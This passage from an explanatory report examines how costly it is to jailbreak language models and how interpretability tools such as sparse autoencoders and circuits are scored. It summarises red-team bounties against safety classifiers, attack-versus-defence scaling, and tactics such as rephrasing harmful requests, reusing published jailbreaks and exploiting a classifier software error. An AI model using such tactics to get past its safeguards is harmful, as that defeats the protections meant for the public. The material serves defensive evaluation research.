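The curve also shows the budget needed to reach a chosen success rate. Against B, the attacker needs about $660 to succeed half the time. When the budget is measured in compute, this figure is called the *compute-to-break*.

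### Attack and defence as models grow

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured the compute that attackers and defenders spend. They worked mostly with classifiers, language models adapted to sort text into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email. An attack succeeds if the model labels a text correctly at first and wrongly after the attacker alters it. The models ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

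Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

*Adversarial training*, in which developers train a model on attacks against itself, helped much more. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts, some from the pool and some unaltered. Within five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Large models needed fewer rounds than small ones to become equally robust, but more compute overall, because each round took more.

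The researchers then calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, and how that amount grows as the defender spends more on adversarial training. With both costs on logarithmic axes, the slope *s* describes the relationship

attack cost ∝ (defence cost)^*s*

If *s* is 1, doubling the defender's compute doubles the compute the attacker needs. In the study, *s* was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute. With a hypothetical *s* of 0.5, doubling the defender's compute would increase the compute the attacker needs by only 41%, and the defender would have to use four times as much to double it.

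The slope compares how fast the attacker's and defender's compute grow, not how much each uses. On a spam task, adversarial training that used 0.001% of the compute used to build the model cut one attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%. The attack used a tenth as much compute as the defence, but the attacker needs that much for every text, while the defender trains only once. The defence may therefore be worthwhile even with a slope below 1, provided that attackers can't reuse their work.

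The curves also shifted in the defender's favour as models grew. Howe and colleagues think that attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it, if the trend continues. That condition is doubtful, because the trend was measured with an attack that the defender already knew about. The slope was worse for the defender when the attack changed, and training gave no reliable protection against one of the altered attacks at any model size.

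Evidence from commercial models gives little reason to expect models to become more robust just by becoming more capable. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they had resisted attacks in a public competition. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort and money companies put into them.

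### Letting the model think for longer

Adversarial training requires the defender to guess what the attacks will look like. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence that doesn't require this guess, which is to let a model use more compute to work through a problem before it answers. The researchers varied this *inference-time compute* and the attacker's resources for two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and measured the attack success rate at each combination.

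In most of the tasks it was obvious whether the attack had worked. For example, the attacker might try to make the model answer 42 to every sum, or output the word "COMPROMISED" after reading a web page. Attackers with more resources succeeded more often, but longer reasoning by the model reduced their success rate, in many cases to almost zero. Longer reasoning also tends to improve a model's ordinary answers, whereas many defences make them worse.

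Longer reasoning helped much less with harmful requests. An AI attacker that could rephrase the request usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading. They say the attacker often ended up with a milder question that the model's policy allowed it to answer, and the grader counted the answer as a success on the original request. The model may have obeyed its policy, but someone with bad intentions might still find the answer useful.

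Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful prompt at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with the other three levels between 15.6 and 16.8. Each average comes from 20 successful prompts, so its margin of error is roughly 40% either way. The difference between the lowest and highest levels is probably real, but the middle three could be in any order.

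Doubling the number of attempts needed is a modest gain, since a person could make 23 attempts in an afternoon. The gain is even smaller if attackers share prompts that work. When the researchers reused prompts that had worked at other levels, 19% also worked at the highest level and 36% at the lowest, with no further effort required from an attacker.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models when the attacker could not see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, more reasoning made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra inference-time compute adds the most robustness to models that are already robust. A developer therefore probably can't substitute longer reasoning for training, and has to pay for the extra compute on every answer.

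### Ten minutes and seven hours

In the UK AI Security Institute's best-known comparison, expert testers looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. Biological misuse is one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. The testers needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one. The UK government, in the press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

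The two times measure somewhat different work. On the earlier system, the testers found and applied a weakness that was already public, so ten minutes is roughly the time needed to reuse a known jailbreak. On the later one, they had to develop a new jailbreak, which took seven hours. If somebody had published a jailbreak for the later system the day before the test, the testers might have broken it in ten minutes too. The absence of a published jailbreak still counts in the later system's favor, especially if the company finds and fixes such faults quickly.

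Two systems are also too few to establish a trend, and the institute describes progress as uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Readers therefore cannot infer from a company's result for biological weapons how well the same model resists requests for help with fraud. Davies also said that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

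The testers who broke the safeguard against biological weapons in seven hours were experts, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer. The institute also argues that safeguards are useful even if they only delay misuse, because governments and companies can use the time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

### A bounty without a winner

The institute credits recent progress to defences including Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers*. These are separate models that check users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. Developers train them on examples that another model generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content.

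In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and estimate that 183 were active. Over two months, the attackers tried to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top prize was $15,000. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give.

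The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports answered all ten questions. One seemed to, but a software error had let through a little text after the classifier flagged it, and the researchers did not attribute this to the classifier. That was a fair way to judge the classifier, but a real attacker could have exploited the error.

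Turning this failure into a lower bound on the hours needed requires an assumption. Suppose people find universal jailbreaks at random, at a constant rate *λ* per hour of work. The probability of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*), which falls to 5% when *λT* is about 3. Finding none in 4,720 hours would then make a rate above one per 1,600 hours unlikely. But people learn as they go, and some attackers are far better than others, so the best could need far fewer hours.

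The prizes may not have attracted the best attackers either. Sharma and colleagues paid out $95,000, about $20 per estimated hour. A government or criminal group could pay much more.

A public demonstration in February 2025, which used eight questions about chemical weapons, had a different outcome. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own account, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

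The demonstration probably understates the effort a real attack would take, because real attackers would face some obstacles that these participants did not. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, although in ordinary use it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses.

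The prototype that survived the two-month bounty also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. This makes its survival much less impressive, since a chatbot that refused everything would survive any bounty. Sharma and colleagues later built a more practical version to block chemical-weapons content. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. On automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The small increases in refusals and compute were measured on a different system from the one that went thousands of hours without a winner, so quoting these results together as the record of one safeguard would be misleading.

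### The successor and its costs

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four systems with similar bounties. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The older system checked questions and answers separately, while the newer ones checked each answer together with its question.

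| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Queries | Jailbreaks per million queries | Added compute (older system = 100) | Traffic refused, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073 |
| One joint classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

Dividing by the number of queries lets us compare bounties of different sizes, but the jailbreak counts are small. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final system's lead is therefore uncertain. The three newer systems together had eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the older system's rate. This is better evidence that reading the question and answer together helps. The bounties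 also differed in which Claude model the classifiers guarded and, in some cases, in their questions and prizes.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. Only one of them found a high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak got the system to answer all eight questions. If all the attackers were equally able and one was lucky, the total is the better measure of the effort needed to break the system. If that person was unusually skilled, a similar attacker might need only about 30 hours.

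A bounty that nobody wins is weak evidence that a safeguard is robust. No participant in the two-stage system's bounty found a jailbreak that answered every question in enough detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with substantial effort and automated tools. Zhu and colleagues' strongest jailbreak also came from an automated search, so a bounty for people typing by hand may miss the attack that takes the least effort.

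The new design mainly made the defence cheaper. A cheap first check screens all the traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one, so

cost = first check + (share passed on × second check)

In the two-stage system, the first check used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the second check uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the system uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43 units. The final system replaced the first check with a *probe*, a simple formula applied to activations the chatbot has already computed, which takes almost no extra compute. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

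Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% for the 2025 system to 0.05%. Compared with the older system in the table, the drop is about a third, and the joint and two-stage systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the classifiers flagged during a month of real traffic. Some of those queries may have been dangerous, so the rate of false refusals could be lower.

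One refusal in 2,000 queries is a small burden for most users, but refusals are not spread evenly. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers caused a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions, and in Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A chemist who uses the chatbot every day could be refused far more often than average.

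## Reconstruction loss and other measures of what an explanation preserves

An interpretability researcher, unlike a tester looking for a jailbreak, usually cannot directly see whether an attempt to explain part of a model has succeeded. One common substitute is to put the explanation in place of the part it describes, run the model, and measure how much of the model's behaviour is preserved.

### Rewriting an activation as a few features

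Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, the activation for a token is a list of numbers. The list has 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model used in several of the studies below. Individual numbers often respond to several unrelated concepts, so reading them one at a time reveals little. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, models represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern spread across the whole list. An activation would then be the sum of a few of these patterns.

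A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to undo this sum. It rewrites an activation as a combination of a few *features* drawn from a large dictionary. An encoder first computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary, which may contain tens of thousands. The autoencoder then sets most of the strengths to zero, for example by keeping only the 50 largest. Finally, a decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results. In the basic design, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe in *SAEBench*, the calculation is

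*h* = ReLU(*W*<sub>E</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>E</sub>)

*x̂* = *W*<sub>D</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>D</sub>

Here *x* is the original activation, *h* is the list of strengths and *x̂* is the rebuilt activation. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. The autoencoder learns the weights *W* and *b* in training, and nobody specifies the features in advance. Researchers name a feature, for example "legal terminology", after looking at the texts on which it is strong.

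Suppose an activation has three numbers, (2.5, 1.7, 0.9). The encoder gives a strength of 3 to a feature with direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), a strength of 1 to a feature with direction (0, 0, 1), and 0 to all the others. The decoder rebuilds the activation as (2.4, 1.8, 1.0). *Mean squared error* is the average of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt numbers. Each difference is 0.1, so the error is 0.01. *L0* is the number of features with a nonzero strength, which is 2. Without the second feature, L0 would fall to 1 and the error would rise to about 0.28.

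That is the basic trade-off. Using more features makes the reconstruction more accurate, but a person then has more features to read. The basic design handles this by training the autoencoder to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*h*‖₁

The first term is the squared error, the second is the sum of the feature strengths, and *λ* sets how heavily the loss penalizes the use of features. Researchers compare autoencoders at the same L0 because using more features tends to reduce the error. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing each design at several values of L0 between 20 and 200.

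Even at the same L0, a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to achieve. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the extreme case, in which an autoencoder with an infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation its own feature. It would have perfect reconstruction and an L0 of 1, the best possible score on both measures, but it would be a lookup table, and nobody would learn anything about the model from it.

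Researchers often report *explained variance*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. An explained variance of 0.85 means the reconstruction's squared error is 15% of the squared error from that guess.

### Loss recovered

A small squared error can still make the model's predictions much worse if the model relies heavily on the missing part. Researchers therefore also put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how well it predicts the next token. They use the *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better.

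loss recovered = (*H*\* − *H*₀) / (*H*<sub>orig</sub> − *H*₀)

*H*<sub>orig</sub> is the loss of the untouched model, *H*\* is the loss with rebuilt activations, and *H*₀ is the loss when researchers replace the activations with zeros. The formula has the same form as performance gap recovered, with the model with zeroed activations as the baseline and the untouched model as the ceiling.

Suppose the untouched model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.2 with the rebuilt activations and to 10.0 when zeros replace the activations. The loss recovered is (3.2 − 10.0) / (3.0 − 10.0), or 0.97. Although this is close to a perfect score of 1, the typical probability the model gives the correct token has fallen from about 5.0% to 4.1%. A 0.2 rise in loss is a large drop in capability, because developers have to add a great deal of training compute to lower the loss by that much.

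In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4. By the formula, it recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with the rebuilt activations predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The score was high largely because the baseline was very poor. Replacing a layer's activations with zeros can destroy nearly everything the model has computed up to that point, so almost any reconstruction will do better. If the example above used a milder baseline with a loss of 5.0, the same autoencoder would score 0.90. The poor baseline also makes improvements look small. An autoencoder that halved the damage, with a loss of 3.1, would raise the score only from 0.97 to 0.99. Gao and colleagues' comparison with training compute is easier to interpret, but it requires a series of similar models trained with known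 amounts of compute, which outside researchers often lack.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) still uses the old formula as part of the evidence for a new method that ties each feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction. The harsh baseline doesn't affect the ranking in that comparison, because two autoencoders on the same layer of the same model share the same *H*₀ and *H*<sub>orig</sub>, so the formula always ranks them by *H*\*. However, readers would be wrong to take a score of 97% to mean that the autoencoder has captured 97% of what the model has learned.

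### Circuit faithfulness

Other researchers try to explain one behaviour at a time by looking for a *circuit*, a small set of a model's components and connections that produces the behaviour. In a test similar to the one for autoencoders, they replace the signals everywhere outside the proposed circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They call this the circuit's *faithfulness*.

The best-studied circuit is one that Wang and colleagues described in 2023 in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the next word should be "Ann". Models give each candidate word a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured how far the score for the right name exceeded the score for the wrong one:

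faithfulness = (lead of the right name in the circuit) / (lead in the full model) × 100%

If "Ann" leads "Tom" by 4.0 in the full model and by 3.5 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 87.5%. Wang and colleagues reported 87%. Faithfulness above 100% means that the right name has a larger lead with only the circuit intact than in the full model, and negative faithfulness means that the wrong name leads.

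In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the measurement with small changes. They replaced connections instead of whole components, used signals from a different sentence instead of an average over many sentences, or replaced the signals at every word instead of only some. These changes moved the score above 100% or below 0%. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' own description of the circuit had a median score well over 100%.

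The order of averaging also matters. Suppose the right name leads by 4 on one sentence and 1 on another in the full model, and by 3 and 2 in the circuit. Averaging the leads first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the faithfulness is 100%. Calculating faithfulness for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The first method hides the circuit's large errors on both sentences. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit matched the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual sentences.

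Some of this disagreement arises because the methods test different claims. If researchers replace signals from outside the circuit with zeros, they also delete the information that the next word should be a name, so a faithful circuit has to compute that too. If they use an average over similar sentences, they keep that information, and the circuit only has to determine which name is right. Neither method is wrong, but a faithfulness score means little unless the researchers say which one they used.

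Miller and colleagues showed the same thing with tiny models that researchers had built from known programs. Even though the programs were known, which circuit counted as correct depended on what replaced the other signals. Earlier work had defined the correct circuit as everything the model needs when the other signals are set to zero. Three automated search methods, which instead replaced signals with ones from other inputs, failed to find all of it. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using that kind of replacement, all three methods found it perfectly.

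### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Automated search has made the choice of score more important, because a program can produce dozens of candidate circuits and researchers have to pick one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing by faithfulness leads researchers to the right one.

They ran four search methods 30 times each on four tasks that GPT-2 and other pretrained language models perform, including the one with the names, and compared circuits of equal size. For the faithfulness score, they compared the probabilities that the circuit and the full model gave to the possible answers. They then took new prompts and, on most tasks, counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, including the full model's mistakes. They counted the circuit that agreed less often as the worse one. In both tests, they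 replaced signals from outside the circuit with signals from other prompts.

The worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. A score unrelated to quality would be wrong about half the time, so faithfulness was informative but far from dependable. The mistakes were mostly small, with the worse circuit agreeing with the model about one or two percentage points less often on average. With 100 test prompts and three sets of replacement signals for each, one point is roughly three answers out of 300, so some of these reversals could be due to chance. Others may reflect a real difference between the two tests, since a circuit can closely match the model's probabilities and still choose a different answer when two answers are nearly tied.

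Replacing signals with zeros caused much larger mistakes. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues swapped some components of known circuits for others. Researchers had built one model's circuit into it, so the right answer was certain. When signals were replaced with zeros, the altered circuit scored higher than the true one in 71.7% of comparisons, even though it agreed with the model an average of 61 percentage points less often in those cases. When signals were replaced with those from other prompts, the altered circuit scored higher in only 1.1% of comparisons.

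Geng and colleagues blame what they call *context distortion*. The components inside a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and replacing those signals changes the conditions in which the circuit works. A circuit can then score well because it copes with the unusual inputs rather than because the model relies on it. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the model's original signals outside the circuits. The better circuit then scored higher in 96 of the 100 pairs, both on new prompts and on those used to choose the signals.

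The 96% is less decisive than it looks, because the researchers tried up to 50 random selections of signals for each pair. With that many attempts, they might have been able to reverse some correct rankings too. The result still shows that the signals outside a circuit can decide which circuit ranks higher. It also casts some doubt on the researchers' definition of "worse", which depends on a test that replaces those signals.

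### Partly random autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) propose a comparison similar to that between a treatment and a placebo in a drug trial. They first made artificial activations by adding together about 20 features at a time from a list of 3,200 they had created. In the more realistic version, some features were common and most were rare. They then trained autoencoders of four designs and counted how many of the true features each one found.

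All four autoencoders had an explained variance of about 0.71, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth found 43%. Almost all the features they found were common. The frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose imply that the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all appearances. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild most of an average activation while missing nearly all the true features. That is a serious weakness for safety work if the concepts that matter most, such as an intention to deceive, are rare.

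Nobody knows the correct features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. One version had fixed random feature directions. Another could adjust its feature directions only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points. A third had fixed random encoder weights, so training could not choose which patterns in an activation each feature responded to. The table gives results for one autoencoder design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

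| Version | Explained variance | Accuracy of one-feature classifiers | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions nearly frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The classifiers sort texts by properties such as topic, and random guessing would score 0.50. The editing test changes one fact in the model, such as which country Paris is in, and checks whether related facts stay the same. The researchers also had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained version and 88% for the one with nearly frozen directions.

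These results undermine a common argument for autoencoders. If a partly random network scores about as well as a trained one, a good score is not evidence that the trained network learned the concepts the model uses. Dictionary size alone may explain some of the scores, since a few of the 73,728 features are likely to match any given topic by chance.

However, the random versions fell further short of the trained autoencoder than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares the trained autoencoder with whichever random version did best on each measure, and no single version did well on all of them. In Korznikov and colleagues' comparisons across models, layers and designs, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 of 30 on the classifiers and 20 of 30 on editing. Even the closest random version in the table left 45% more squared error than the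 trained one.

Calling these versions "random" also overstates their handicap. The researchers trained the rest of each version's network on 500 million tokens. The frozen directions in the table were random, but the researchers drew them to match the spread of real activations. The nearly frozen directions could still change considerably during training. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of lining up exactly with a given true feature. But after turning by 37 degrees, it can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature it started out unrelated to, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The nearly frozen version may therefore have scored well partly because it had learned something real. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers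 evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

### Cheap, stable and necessary

The best argument for reconstruction measures is that researchers can compute them on any text, without labelled data or a judge, and get nearly the same result on every run.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared reconstruction measures with the other scores in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each and checked which scores could distinguish the variants. Only seven of 34 scores could do so with confidence, and four of those were reconstruction measures. Mean squared error was the most stable score during training and separated the autoencoders most clearly. Researchers testing whether a small design change made any difference may have few other measures to rely on. Chanin warns, however,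 that stability does not make a score valid.

Reconstruction can also rule out explanations. If replacing a layer with its reconstruction makes a model's predictions much worse, the features cannot be a complete account of that layer. In Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 result, the 16 million features were missing whatever accounted for the difference between the model's performance with the reconstruction and its original performance. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between error and sparsity "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an autoencoder.

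A low circuit score is harder to interpret. It may mean that the circuit is incomplete, or that the replacement signals disrupted components that work normally in the full model. Researchers can partly guard against this ambiguity by trying several kinds of replacement, because a circuit that scores low under all of them is a poor candidate.

### Why preserving behaviour does not explain it

A complete copy of a model preserves all of its behaviour but doesn't explain it. Similarly, the most faithful circuit is the whole network. Researchers avoid these useless answers by requiring a small circuit or a low L0, but having few parts does not guarantee that a person can understand them or that the model uses them.

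Brzozowski and Chung note that retraining an autoencoder on the same data from a different random starting point often produces a substantially different dictionary of features. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features appeared in both of two such dictionaries. Each dictionary may be partly right, and both may reconstruct the activations equally well, so a researcher who finds a "deception" feature in only one of them can't use reconstruction loss to decide whether to trust it.

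An average over ordinary text also gives almost no weight to rare behaviour. Suppose an explanation fails completely on one token in 10,000, raising the loss on that token by 10. The average loss rises by 0.001, and the loss recovered in the earlier example would fall by about 0.0001. If a model behaved badly only on such rare tokens, an explanation could miss all of its bad behaviour with no visible effect on the score.

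None of these measures tests the descriptions people give features. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automated test gave the description "the word *stop*" a high score because it covered every case in which the feature was active, even though it also covered many in which the feature was inactive.

Gao and colleagues tried a stricter test on GPT-2 that also evaluates the description of each feature. A program described each feature as a set of short text patterns that should activate it. The researchers then discarded the feature's real strengths, predicted them from the patterns alone, rebuilt the model's activations from the predictions and measured its loss. A vague description does badly on this test because it predicts the feature in the wrong places, and an accurate description of an unimportant feature improves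 the result only a little. The patterns preserved more of GPT-2's performance than an explanation based only on pairs of neighbouring tokens, which is a weak baseline. The researchers chose these patterns because they need little compute, and acknowledge that they can capture only very simple features.

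## Interpretability tools tested on practical tasks

Researchers can also judge a sparse autoencoder by how well it performs on a *downstream task*. This is a practical job, such as detecting harmful requests, on which researchers compare an interpretability tool with other methods. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explain the idea in *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*. They wanted a task that they could describe without mentioning interpretability. Since there is no list of a language model's true features to check an autoencoder against, researchers can instead count how many harmful requests a detector catches and compare that number with a simpler detector's.

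### Four jobs and their simpler rivals

The most common job is to detect a concept in a model's activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the baseline, a *linear probe*. It gives each number in the activation *x* a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*x* + *b*)))

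A training program chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. To make a probe from an autoencoder, researchers find the *k* features whose average strength differs most between the two groups, and fit the same formula to those *k* strengths. This probe has less information than the ordinary one, but researchers hoped it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples, and so work better on unfamiliar ones.

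A second task is to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. If every doctor in a set of training biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman, the classifier may learn to recognise gender instead of profession. Researchers set the autoencoder's gender features to zero and measure how much better the classifier then recognises professions.

In *steering*, researchers force a feature to a chosen strength while the model writes. If they raise a baseball feature from strength *z* to *α*, and leave everything else in the activation alone, the new activation is

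*x*′ = *x* + (*α* − *z*)*d*

where *d* is the feature's direction. The simpler rival is a prompt telling the model to write about baseball.

The last task is to predict which texts will make a feature fire (give it a strength above zero), using a language model's description of the feature. This tests the description more than any practical use, and averaging accuracy across features can make an autoencoder look more interpretable than it is. Suppose predictions are 90% accurate for 99 features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens, and 55% accurate for one that fires on 30%. The plain average is 90%, but most of the feature activity a person would see in a typical text would come from the feature with 55% accuracy. Weighting each feature by how often it fires lowers the average to 64%. Smith and colleagues explored a weighting of this kind.

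### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most researchers were judging new autoencoder designs by reconstruction alone. Its eight measures include loss recovered, probing, the removal of misleading cues, the prediction of when features fire, and the fact-editing test that Korznikov and colleagues later used. Another measure tests whether suppressing biology features makes the model worse at questions about dangerous biology but not at other subjects.

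The remaining two test whether features correspond cleanly to concepts. *Feature absorption* occurs when a feature fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover because other features fire on them instead. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. *Targeted probe perturbation* switches off the features most closely linked to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether the model's activations become less informative about that class alone.

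Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, ranked fifth of the seven on reconstruction when autoencoders used fewer than 100 features at a time. But at the sparsity levels researchers typically use, it did best on five of the eight measures.

Enlarging the dictionaries from about 4,000 features to 65,000 gave a similar result. Reconstruction generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and most of the other designs also became worse at removing misleading cues. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have preferred the larger dictionaries.

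SAEBench ranks autoencoders against each other. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of the tasks, so a top-ranked design can still be a worse choice than a simpler method for those tasks.

### Testing the tests

Chanin, also one of SAEBench's authors, audited six of its evaluations in 2026. He first ran each one five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random choices made during the test. He then used the spread of the results to calculate how far apart two autoencoders' scores must be for a researcher to trust the difference.

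| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Predicting when features fire | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing a misleading cue, 10 features off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the last measure, an autoencoder would have to score nearly twice the average before anyone could be confident that it was better. Using more datasets may help. In the two probing rows, the smallest difference that the version with 113 datasets can detect is about a ninth of the smallest that the version with five can detect.

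Chanin then scored autoencoders repeatedly during training, when a good measure should rise. With 500 features switched off, the scores for removing misleading cues and for targeted probe perturbation both fell. With only ten switched off, a standard setting, the cue-removal score still fell for two of the four autoencoders in the main comparison. A researcher relying on that score would have concluded that training was making those two autoencoders worse.

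A measure can be steady and rise with training but still track the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, and added a perfect autoencoder that contained the true directions. On cue removal at its standard setting, the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When 500 features were turned off, cue removal scores had a correlation of −0.64 with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones, so better autoencoders tended to score lower. For targeted probe perturbation at its standard setting, the same correlation was about zero.

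Probing did much better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks involving features that the autoencoders had the capacity to learn. But some of its tasks were too easy. With 16 features, almost all the trained autoencoders detected a single known feature with more than 99% accuracy, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The hardest test compared four variants of a single design (Matryoshka), each trained three times. Only seven of the 34 scores distinguished the variants: the four reconstruction measures, two scores from the 113-dataset version of probing, and one from fact editing. On nine other scores, each of the three training runs produced a different winner. A researcher who had trained each variant only once would have seen a clear winner on any of these nine, but it would probably have been the wrong one.

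It is not very surprising that mean squared error is steady, since training directly reduces it and it averages over every activation instead of a few labelled concepts. Its connection to usefulness is doubtful, but researchers who hoped to replace it with more practical measures will find that most of those are too noisy for comparing small design changes.

The audit also weakens part of SAEBench's case, because cue removal and targeted probe perturbation were two of the five measures on which Matryoshka did best. Probing, fact editing and absorption still support the conclusion that reconstruction does not reliably predict other scores, though Chanin did not audit absorption.

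### Probing on 113 datasets

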